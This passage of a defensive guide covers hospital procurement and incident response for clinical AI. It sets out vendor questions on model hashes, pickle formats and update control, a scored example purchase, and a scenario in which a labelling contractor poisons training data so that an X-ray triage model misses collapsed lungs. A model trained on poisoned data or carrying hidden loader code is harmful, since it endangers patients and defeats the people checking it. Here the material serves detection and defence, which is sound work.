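| Security incident | 24 to 48 hours | 2 hours if Critical, 24 hours otherwise, in the sample clause |
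| AI-related breach of patient information | 2 days, in the BAA | The same |
| Retirement of the product | 12 to 18 months' notice | The same |

The 72 hours could mean the notice a hospital gets before a patch or the time a vendor has to supply one. The sample clause is worse, because it requires release notes for all changes, including security updates, 30 days before deployment. A hospital that copied it would delay urgent fixes by a month. The contract should set a deadline for supplying urgent patches and let the hospital waive the notice period.

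For incidents, the hospital should choose the shorter notification periods and use them in both the contract and the BAA. The contract also needs to define when each period starts, for example when the vendor first has reason to suspect an incident, and to cover incidents at the vendor's own suppliers. The malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI for less than three hours, so even two hours' notice might not have prevented a theft, but it would have let the hospital change any exposed passwords sooner.

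### What the guide leaves out

The guide is strong on privacy, bias, the vendor's suppliers and control of updates. Its Appendix G has 25 general questions for vendors and 69 about AI, including which third-party models the vendor uses and how it prevents data poisoning. None of the 94 asks for the model files' format, hashes or signatures.

The other appendices don't fill this gap. Appendix E has 17 sample contract clauses on subjects such as encryption, penetration tests and audits. Appendix I sets out the testing evidence a vendor should provide, and the item closest to filling the gap is a version history. A vendor could satisfy all three appendices and still supply a pickle file that the hospital cannot match to any record.

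One of the sample clauses forbids the customer from reverse engineering the product or trying to extract the model. A vendor could argue that this bars the hospital from unpacking an installed product to hash or scan its weights, so the contract needs an explicit exception for these checks.

The council tells small hospitals to concentrate on the essential questions, but Appendix G doesn't mark which ones are essential. Questions about warranties, data retention and data ownership also appear almost word for word in both of its lists.

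The guide excludes AI that a hospital develops itself. Case B also has no contract to negotiate, because the engineer downloaded the checkpoint for free. The hospital's own release gates therefore have to provide the checks.

The guide's contributors include people from the suppliers Philips, BD and Boston Scientific as well as from hospitals. One of its two co-leads, Ed Gaudet, is chief executive of Censinet, which sells risk-assessment software to healthcare organisations. Suppliers' involvement may have influenced what the guide asks for, but a hospital can also point to it if a vendor calls the terms unreasonable.

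Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about security threats, published *Frontier AI in the Health Sector: Managing Supply Chain and Vendor Risk* on July 14, 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight* (2026), the paper recommends that hospitals:

- write procurement policies specifically for AI
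- require more transparency about models, training data, software dependencies and subcontractors
- monitor AI systems continuously instead of relying on a single assessment
- include AI in their existing risk and compliance programmes
- set contract terms for incident reports, model updates and accountability

These recommendations support the council's approach but are more general. "Transparency about models" could mean a page of description or a list of file hashes, so the hospital has to specify which.

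### Questions to add

The questions below cover what the guide omits. They ask for things AppSec can check.

| Question | Evidence to request | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What format are the model files in? | A list of every model file and its format | Data-only, or a pickle that the product loads with PyTorch's weights-only setting | "Industry-standard", with no name |
| 2. What is each file's hash? | A list for each release, sent separately from the software | The hashes match the installed files | One hash for the whole installer |
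| 3. Does the product check its model files before loading them? | A demonstration with an altered file | It refuses the file and records why | An answer about encrypted downloads |
| 4. Which pre-trained model did you start from? | Publisher, name, revision and hash | All four, and the vendor kept the original file | "We trained it ourselves", with nothing about the starting weights |
| 5. How did you first load that model? | Software versions and settings at the time | An isolated machine, or a restricted loader with no known flaws | Nobody knows |
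| 6. What did you scan, and with which tool? | Full reports, including skipped files | Scans of the original download and the finished product | A letter stating that the product contains no malware |
| 7. How did you test for hidden behaviour? | Methods, cases and results | Specific tests and an account of their limits | Accuracy figures only |
| 8. Which tools build and scan your releases? | Names, versions and how the vendor fixes them | Fixed commits; scanners with no access to publishing credentials | "See the SBOM" |
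| 9. Who can send an update to our server? | The procedure and a recent approval record | Two people approve each release | One person or a shared account |
| 10. Does your product derive from the file with this hash? | A timed trial with a hash the hospital chooses | A reply within one working day | The vendor has to ask around |

Question 10 tests whether the vendor's records work, which a written description of its record-keeping would not show. The hospital can choose the hash of a well-known public model that the vendor probably doesn't use, so that the answer reveals little about the product.

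### Case A: scoring the answers

The vendor's answers, the scores and the sums of money in this example are illustrative. AppSec stops the signature and sends the vendor the ten questions. Each answer scores 2 if the evidence meets the requirement, 1 if it partly does or if the hospital has only the vendor's word, and 0 if it does not. The hospital sets these rules before reading the answers:

- 16 to 20 points: approve
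- 10 to 15 points: approve with conditions
- fewer than 10 points: postpone the decision or reject the product
- a zero for hashes, base model, first load or control of updates: no approval, whatever the total

| Question | First answer | After follow-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | Pickle, loaded with the weights-only setting in PyTorch 2.8 | No change | 1, then 1 |
| 2. Hashes | One, for the installer | One for each of the two model files | 1, then 2 |
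| 3. Check before loading | None | None until a later release | 0, then 0 |
| 4. Base model | Publisher and name | Revision and hash, which match the hub's current copy | 1, then 2 |
| 5. First load | No record | An engineer's workstation in October 2024, with PyTorch's default settings | 0, then 1 |
| 6. Scans | Finished product only | Original download too, with full reports and no alerts | 1, then 2 |
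| 7. Hidden behaviour | Accuracy figures | No change | 0, then 0 |
| 8. Build tools | Names without versions | Versions, and logs showing that no affected Trivy component ran in March 2026 | 1, then 2 |
| 9. Control of updates | One engineer can approve a release | No change | 1, then 1 |
| 10. Hash trial | Reply after six working days | Reply within one day in a second trial | 1, then 2 |
| Total | | | 7, then 13 |

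The first answers score 7 out of 20, so the hospital postpones its decision. The follow-up answers bring the total to 13, enough for approval with conditions.

The answer about the first load is the hardest to judge. Any code in the checkpoint would have run on the engineer's workstation, which the vendor replaced in 2025. The saved checkpoint matches the hub's copy and triggers no scanner alerts, but neither fact rules out hidden code. AppSec gives the answer 1 point. If it had stayed at 0, the total of 12 would still have been in the range for conditional approval, but the rule about zeros would have blocked the purchase.

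### Case A: contract and delivery

The hospital turns the remaining gaps into contract conditions.

| Gap | Condition |
|---|---|
| The product doesn't check its model files | The vendor adds a hash check within nine months. Until then, a hospital program compares the hashes every hour |
| The weights are in a pickle | The vendor moves to a data-only format in the next major release and retests the whole product |
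| One engineer can approve an update | The vendor requires two approvals within 60 days. Until then, the hospital opens the remote connection only for agreed updates |
| No tests for hidden behaviour | The vendor tests each release on masked X-rays and sends the results |
| Doubt about the first load | The vendor keeps the original checkpoint and reports any later finding about it within 24 hours |

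The product costs $120,000 a year. The hospital holds back 15% of the first year's payment, or $18,000, until the vendor has added the hash check and the second approval. If the vendor misses either deadline, the hospital can end the contract without a penalty.

Four further clauses would suit most AI purchases. Like the council's sample clauses, they need a lawyer's review.

- "Vendor warrants that its written answers to Customer's security questions are accurate and shall correct them if they change."
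- "Nothing in this Agreement prevents Customer from listing, hashing or scanning files in the installed product, or from testing its outputs."
- "Vendor shall notify Customer at least 30 days before changing a base model, a training dataset or the supplier of either. Customer may waive this period for a security fix."
- "Within one working day of a request, Vendor shall state whether any release supplied to Customer derives from a named model, dataset or file hash."

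The hospital pays the rest of the first year's fee only after the product passes an acceptance test. Clinical engineering installs the product on a test server that can reach only a copy of the image archive, then tests it with AppSec and a radiologist.

| Test | Pass condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes | Both model files match the vendor's separate list | Pass |
| Scan the files | AppSec can explain every alert | Pass, with no alerts |
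| Watch connections | The product contacts only the archive | Fail: it also tries to contact the hub when it starts |
| Alter one byte in a copy of the weights | The hospital's program raises an alert within an hour | Pass, after 35 minutes |
| Run 200 archived X-rays with known collapsed lungs | It detects at least 85% | Pass: 184, or 92% |
| Run 3,000 recent X-rays, then masked copies | Results change for no more than 15 | Pass: 5 change |
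| Switch the product off | X-rays return to their usual order within 15 minutes | Pass, after 8 minutes |

The product tries to contact the hub because a leftover setting makes it look for a newer configuration file. Anyone who took over the checkpoint publisher's account could have used that setting to change how the product behaves. The hospital's firewall would block the connection, but the vendor also removes the setting, and AppSec repeats the whole test on the corrected release. The 200 archived cases include at least 33 women over 70 so that the hospital can check that group separately.

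AppSec spends 21 hours on the purchase: nine on the answers and follow-up, four on the contract and eight on the acceptance test. The radiologist spends six hours reviewing X-rays where the product and the original report disagree.

### Relying on the supplier's word

The council's questions mostly ask vendors to describe their practices, so a vendor with good writers and poor security could score well. The guide has no data on whether vendors with better answers have fewer incidents. A hospital should therefore not treat a high score, including the 13 points in case A, as a measured probability of safety.

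Breach figures also don't show whether suppliers' answers to security questions predict incidents. TechInformed's *HSCC issues healthcare guide for third-party AI risk* cites a 2025 review in which 33.8% (about 281) of 831 ransomware incidents reported by healthcare providers between 2016 and 2024 involved a business associate. That percentage doesn't show how these suppliers had answered security questions, or how many suppliers with similar answers had no incident.

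A hospital can rely less on answers it cannot check. It can catch a wrong hash or a failed demonstration during the purchase, and the warranty gives it a remedy if a statement later proves false. AppSec can also record which answers turned out to be wrong. Over several years, a group of hospitals could use these records to find out which questions are worth asking.

An outside assessor's certificate is stronger evidence than the vendor's own statement. According to IAPP, the HITRUST r2, a two-year validated assessment, is widely considered the gold standard. The hospital should still ask which of the vendor's systems the assessor examined, because a certificate for the vendor's cloud service may not cover the computers on which it trains models. The certificate also won't identify which model checkpoint a product uses.

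### Trade secrets

Vendors have a fair reason to protect their training methods and data, but much of the evidence buyers ask for discloses very little. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hash, and the file format reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so it is hard to justify withholding either on grounds of secrecy.

The base model is a harder case because the hash of a public checkpoint identifies it to anyone who looks it up, which could help a competitor. The hospital can offer a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent assessor see the record and confirm that it is complete. The council's sample audit clause already allows outside auditors who accept confidentiality obligations. If the vendor still refuses, it can agree to check any hash or dataset name the hospital sends. This is enough to respond to a warning, but it depends on the vendor's records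 and honesty. For a High or Critical product, the hospital should score this arrangement no higher than 1.

### Hosted models

Most of the ten questions still apply to a hosted model, but the hospital has to rely on the supplier's evidence because it can't examine the files itself. It can add requirements that it is able to observe:

- Each response includes the exact model version, and the hospital keeps it in its logs.
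- The hospital can stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.
- The service refuses a request if the agreed version is unavailable, instead of switching to another.

The hospital can also run the same test cases every week and investigate any sudden change in the results. This would catch a careless switch of models but probably not a backdoor, and a dishonest supplier could report the wrong version. The risk may be acceptable for drafting letters that staff check. If a system changes treatment without review, the hospital's lack of access to the files is a good reason to choose a product that runs on its own servers.

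A vendor can't always promise the council's 12 to 18 months' notice of retirement, because its model maker may give less. The hospital should ask the vendor what notice period is in its contract with the model maker. In the inventory described earlier, four text tools run on model M, so one set of evidence from M's maker could serve all four purchases.

### Small hospitals

Many hospitals already find more security problems than they can fix. TechTarget's *Healthcare struggles with risk remediation in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the remediation rate among clients of Fortified Health Security fell from 23.3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 6.4% in the same quarter of 2026, and that identified risks stayed open for 345 days on average. The company attributes much of this to staff shortages. Its clients may not be typical, but sending 94 questions to every vendor would probably add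 to the backlog.

A small hospital could start with four of the ten: the file hashes, the base model, control of updates and the hash trial. These take little expertise to judge, and the answers are useful if someone later reports a bad component. The small hospital can leave the others to a larger partner hospital buying the same release. If the hashes match, the partner's file scan applies to both hospitals, although each still has to test the product on its own patients.

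Shared guidance may also help. In August, the Coalition for Health AI (2026), a nonprofit, announced a work group of nearly 100 members that plans to publish cybersecurity playbooks at the end of 2026. The playbooks will focus on threats from the most capable AI models, so they may not cover purchasing in detail.

Weak bargaining power is harder to fix. A small hospital can press for terms when it has two bidders or when a renewal is due, and it can ask a purchasing group to negotiate for all its members. It will probably get little from its health record supplier, because switching would cost far more than the AI feature is worth. It can then leave the feature off, as the council's template policy requires until a review is complete. If clinicians need it, the hospital can limit the data the feature receives, keep a manual alternative and have a named executive accept the remaining risk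 in writing.

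## Responding when a model or component is found to be compromised

Suppose the hospital in case A installs version 4.2 of its triage product on March 1, 2027. On March 15 the vendor calls to say that someone at its labelling contractor deliberately mislabelled X-rays in the fine-tuning data, and that version 4.2 learned to treat some collapsed lungs as routine. The hospital has to decide quickly whether to switch the product off, then find out whether any patient was harmed.

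The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide has a procedure for such incidents and a playbook template for hospitals to fill in. The stages are detection, triage, containment, recovery and review. The council's third-party guide covers the vendor's part. The council also announced work on a separate playbook for AI security operations in *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025), but it does not seem to have published it yet.

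### Detection

A hospital may learn of a problem from a monitoring alert, a clinician's safety report, a vendor, an outside security warning, an internal audit or a patient's complaint. These reach different departments. A radiologist who reports a missed collapsed lung will normally tell the patient-safety office, whose staff may not consider tampering. The council wants such reports to reach staff who can assess AI incidents. The patient-safety office could forward every report that mentions an AI tool to AppSec the same day.

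The playbook template leaves the alert thresholds blank, so each hospital has to set its own. Its example of a model failure is a sepsis model whose sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches) drops from 0.85 to 0.60. A hospital would need roughly 20 confirmed sepsis cases to have a good chance of noticing a drop that large. At five cases a week, that would take about a month, and a smaller drop would take much longer to find.

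Slow notice from the vendor also exposes more patients. At 120 X-rays a day, another 360 patients are exposed if the vendor takes the 72 hours allowed in the governance guide, compared with about 10 if it calls within two hours.

### Triage

The council wants the response team to establish which patients and decisions the incident may have affected, whether anyone needs urgent care, whether the problem is still going on, and which authorities the hospital must notify. In the template, the chief information security officer is the incident commander and the chief medical officer is the clinical safety lead.

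One of the template's six incident categories is "supply chain compromise", which could mean a checkpoint that ran hostile code or one that was trained on poisoned data. These need different investigations, so the team should check early whether code ran and whether the model's results changed.

| | Hostile code ran on loading | The model behaves harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What did the attacker reach or copy? | Which past results were wrong, and did they affect care? |
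| Patients involved | Everyone whose records the computer or its accounts could reach | Everyone whose case the model processed |
| Period | From the first load until the hospital cuts off access, even if the model never went into clinical use | From the first clinical use of the bad version until its removal |
| Best evidence | Computer memory and disk, network logs, image-archive access logs | Weights, settings, and logs of results and versions |
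| Who leads | Chief information security officer, with the privacy officer | Chief medical officer, with the patient-safety officer |

Suppose the engineer in case B used 400 patients' scans, but the account on the workstation could open the images of 250,000 patients. If the hostile code ran, the investigation covers all 250,000. HIPAA presumes that unauthorised access to patient information is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data. Archive logs showing that the account opened only the 400 scans, and network logs with no unexplained transfers, could help the hospital show this. If the hospital deletes its network logs after 30 days and the engineer loaded the file 90 days ago, the logs from that day are gone, and the hospital may have to notify far more people.

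Hostile code can also alter a model's weights, so an incident can belong in both columns. The team should run both investigations until it can rule out one type of compromise.

### Containment

The first step is to stop the tool from influencing care. For the triage product, clinical engineering blocks its connection to the radiologists' list, and X-rays return to their usual order. Switching off a triage tool always disrupts clinical work to some extent, although the council wants containment to avoid this. Emergency doctors can phone the radiologist about any patient they suspect has a collapsed lung, which recovers some of the lost time.

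Manual work may be slower than staff remember. The governance guide warns that clinicians can lose skills through long reliance on AI, and it requires testing each manual procedure at least once a year. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), a post from ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness agency, points hospitals to federal guidance on keeping downtime procedures current.

The next step is to save the evidence before repairing anything. Reinstalling the product would overwrite the weights, and restarting the computer would erase its memory. If hostile code may have run, staff should disconnect the computer from the network but leave it switched on until a specialist has copied its memory. They should also block the vendor's remote connection, because a well-meant update could replace files that investigators need. Some containers delete themselves when they stop, so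 staff should copy a container's files before stopping it.

| What to save | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Weights, with their hash | Whether this was the file AppSec approved |
| Configuration and any prompt templates | Whether someone changed the model's behaviour without touching the weights |
| Logs of inputs, results and versions | Which patients the model assessed, and with which version |
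| Access and network logs | Who changed the files, and whether data left the hospital |
| Memory and disk copies | Whether code ran, including code that never saved itself to disk |

Staff record the hash of each copy and who has handled it, then work only on duplicates. They should not open a suspect pickle file to see what it does.

After that, AppSec replaces the tool's credentials, including the account it uses to read the image archive, its access keys for other services and the certificates that identify its server. AppSec should create the new credentials on a clean computer. It should also revoke all the old ones together, which Trivy's maintainers did not do. If an attacker is still copying data, AppSec should revoke access first, even if it has not finished copying the evidence.

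AppSec also searches the inventory by file hash, base model and dataset names for other tools that share the compromised component. If that component is version 2 of model M, switching off all three text tools that run on it would put a lot of writing back on the same doctors. The hospital might instead first stop the tool whose output gets the least checking and require a full read of everything the others produce.

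### Reviewing past patients

The figures in this example are illustrative. Version 4.2 ran for 14 days and processed 120 X-rays a day, so the review covers 14 × 120 = 1,680 studies. The product changed the priority of 8% of them, or about 134. The review starts with these, because the product affected when someone read them and a radiologist who saw the flag may have been inclined to agree with it. At five minutes per study, reviewing the 134 takes about 11 hours, while reviewing all 1,680 would take 140 hours.

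The 134 are not enough in this incident, however. The fault makes the product overlook collapsed lungs, and an overlooked X-ray keeps its ordinary place in the queue, so the worst delays are probably among the other 1,546 studies. Radiologists have since read those too, so staff can search their reports for collapsed lungs that the product did not flag. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, there should be about 17 in the two weeks, and the product would have missed one or two at the 92% detection rate from the acceptance test. If the search finds nine, the fault has probably affected patients. For each missed case, a clinician checks how long the X-ray waited, what happened in the meantime and whether the patient needs to come back.

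The search is much easier if the vendor knows what triggers the fault. For example, if the mislabelled X-rays all came from one brand of portable machine, the hospital could start with its own X-rays from that brand.

These numbers depend on logs that show which version assessed each study and what it did. Suppose the logs lack the version, and the last confirmed hash of a good version is 60 days old:

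| What the logs record | Studies in the review | Studies to read first |
|---|---|---|
| Version and changes in priority | 1,680 | 134 |
| Version only | 1,680 | All 1,680 |
| Changes in priority only | 7,200 | 576 |
| Neither | 7,200 | All 7,200 |

Under the contract in case A, a hospital program checks the model's hash every hour. The program's records could supply the missing dates, but only if it saves the result of every check, not just the alerts. When an AI result informed a clinical decision, the council recommends keeping its log for as long as the medical record.

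### Whom to tell, and when

The main US deadlines are below. A hospital should always tell the vendor immediately, to get help and because other customers may have the same fault.

| Recipient | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Breach of their health information | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| Department of Health and Human Services | The same breach | With the patient notices if it involves 500 people or more; otherwise within 60 days of the end of the year |
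| State authorities | Depends on the state | Sometimes 30 days or less |
| FDA and the manufacturer | A medical device may have caused or contributed to a death | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer (the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | A device may have caused or contributed to a serious injury | 10 working days |
| CISA | Voluntary for now | 72 hours under the proposed rule |
| Health-ISAC | Voluntary | As soon as there is something others can check, such as a file hash |

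A hospital must also notify the local media if a breach involves more than 500 residents of one state. In the EU and the UK, a hospital generally has 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the data protection authority, and must tell patients without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

The time limits for device reports can start running during the review. If a clinician finds on March 22 that a delayed reading may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital has until April 5 to tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has its own reporting duties to the FDA. In case B there is no outside manufacturer, so the imaging group should report the file to the lab that made the model and to the hub.

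The council's playbook includes reporting under CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but the reporting requirement is not yet in force. The final rule was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect early in 2027, with an exception for some incidents that organisations have already reported to another federal agency, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule would cover substantial incidents in which someone without authority jeopardises a system's integrity, so it might cover deliberate poisoning but probably not an honest labelling mistake. The proposed rule would also require organisations to preserve records, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements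 Closer* (2026).

HIPAA's 60-day notification deadline does not apply to a patient whose X-ray waited too long but whose data nobody exposed, so the timing should depend on medical need. A clinician should phone anyone who may need treatment the same day, and the hospital can write to the others once it has reviewed their cases. The third-party guide leaves other decisions about telling patients to law and hospital policy, and sets no threshold for telling people whose results turned out to be correct. Writing to all 1,680 would worry many people who came to no harm, but writing only to those with confirmed delays would leave out anyone the review missed. The case for telling the whole group is stronger if the review had to rely on incomplete logs.

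### Why going back to the old version can fail

Reinstalling version 4.1 looks like the obvious repair, and for ordinary software it often works. The council warns that returning to an earlier model is harder, partly because the cause may lie in training data. There are several ways it could go wrong in case A:

- The contractor may have begun mislabelling X-rays before the vendor trained version 4.1. The vendor has to compare the training data for each release, not only the latest.
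- Version 4.1 may use a library with a security flaw that version 4.2 fixed.
- The hospital may have changed its X-ray machines or image archive since it last tested version 4.1.
- Restoring the weights without the matching configuration could leave version 4.1 with version 4.2's settings.

The supplier of a hosted model may already have retired the old version. The third-party guide therefore calls for a shortened revalidation of the restored model in its current environment and a written reason for the decision. Even a successful rollback does not correct errors the bad version left behind, such as a wrong discharge summary that another clinic has already copied into its records.

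If the fault came from the base checkpoint, every version built on it could have the same problem, and the vendor would need to start from a different base model.

### When the vendor will not share the model

Unlike the hospital in case A, a customer of a hosted service has neither the installed files nor the right to examine them, and can only ask the supplier in writing to preserve the model, its logs and its training records. The council recommends that contracts require vendors to take part in the investigation and recovery.

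If the vendor gives only a summary, the hospital can rerun stored cases and compare the results with clinicians' findings, but it cannot establish when the fault entered the model, whether there is a second trigger or whether the corrected version still contains the fault. An independent assessor could examine some of these questions but could not rule out a hidden backdoor.

If the vendor cannot or will not say when the compromise began, the hospital should count from the first release that might contain the compromised component, which may mean reviewing months of patient cases. If the tool affects treatment and the vendor can't explain the fault, it is safer to leave the tool off and look for a product with a different base model.

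### Returning to use

Before a tool goes back into use, the council requires the hospital to find and fix the root cause, decide which patients need follow-up and reconsider the tool's risk rating. The model must also pass its original tests again and a further test on cases representative of the incident period. The further test matters because a poisoned version may have passed the original ones.

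The 1,680 studies from the two weeks are a good second test for a corrected version. If it shows no obvious failures on them, the hospital can be 95% confident that such failures affect fewer than about 1 in 560 similar patients. A radiologist who cannot see either version's results should settle the disputed cases, because some of the original reports may have followed the bad version's flags.

If nobody can trace the poisoned data, the hospital may be unable to find the root cause. It can then replace the model with one that doesn't share its history, and record why. After an intrusion, AppSec should rebuild the affected computer from clean software and reopen the vendor's connection only once the vendor has shown that its systems are secure. The corrected tool can first run alongside normal care, as a major update would.

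The post-incident review covers how long the hospital took to notice the problem, whether containment worked, what happened to patients and whether the reports went out on time. For case A, a useful change would be to ask the vendor how it now checks the contractor's labels.

Hospitals can find many of these gaps in advance through tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. The governance guide recommends holding at least one a year and covering each of the six incident categories at least once every two years. The health sector's first national exercise, held on July 21 and 22, 2026, examined how hospitals would coordinate and share information during a widespread disruption, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026). A hospital's own exercise can test whether staff are able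 to list every X-ray the triage product assessed on a chosen day in the past three months, with the version it used and any change in priority.
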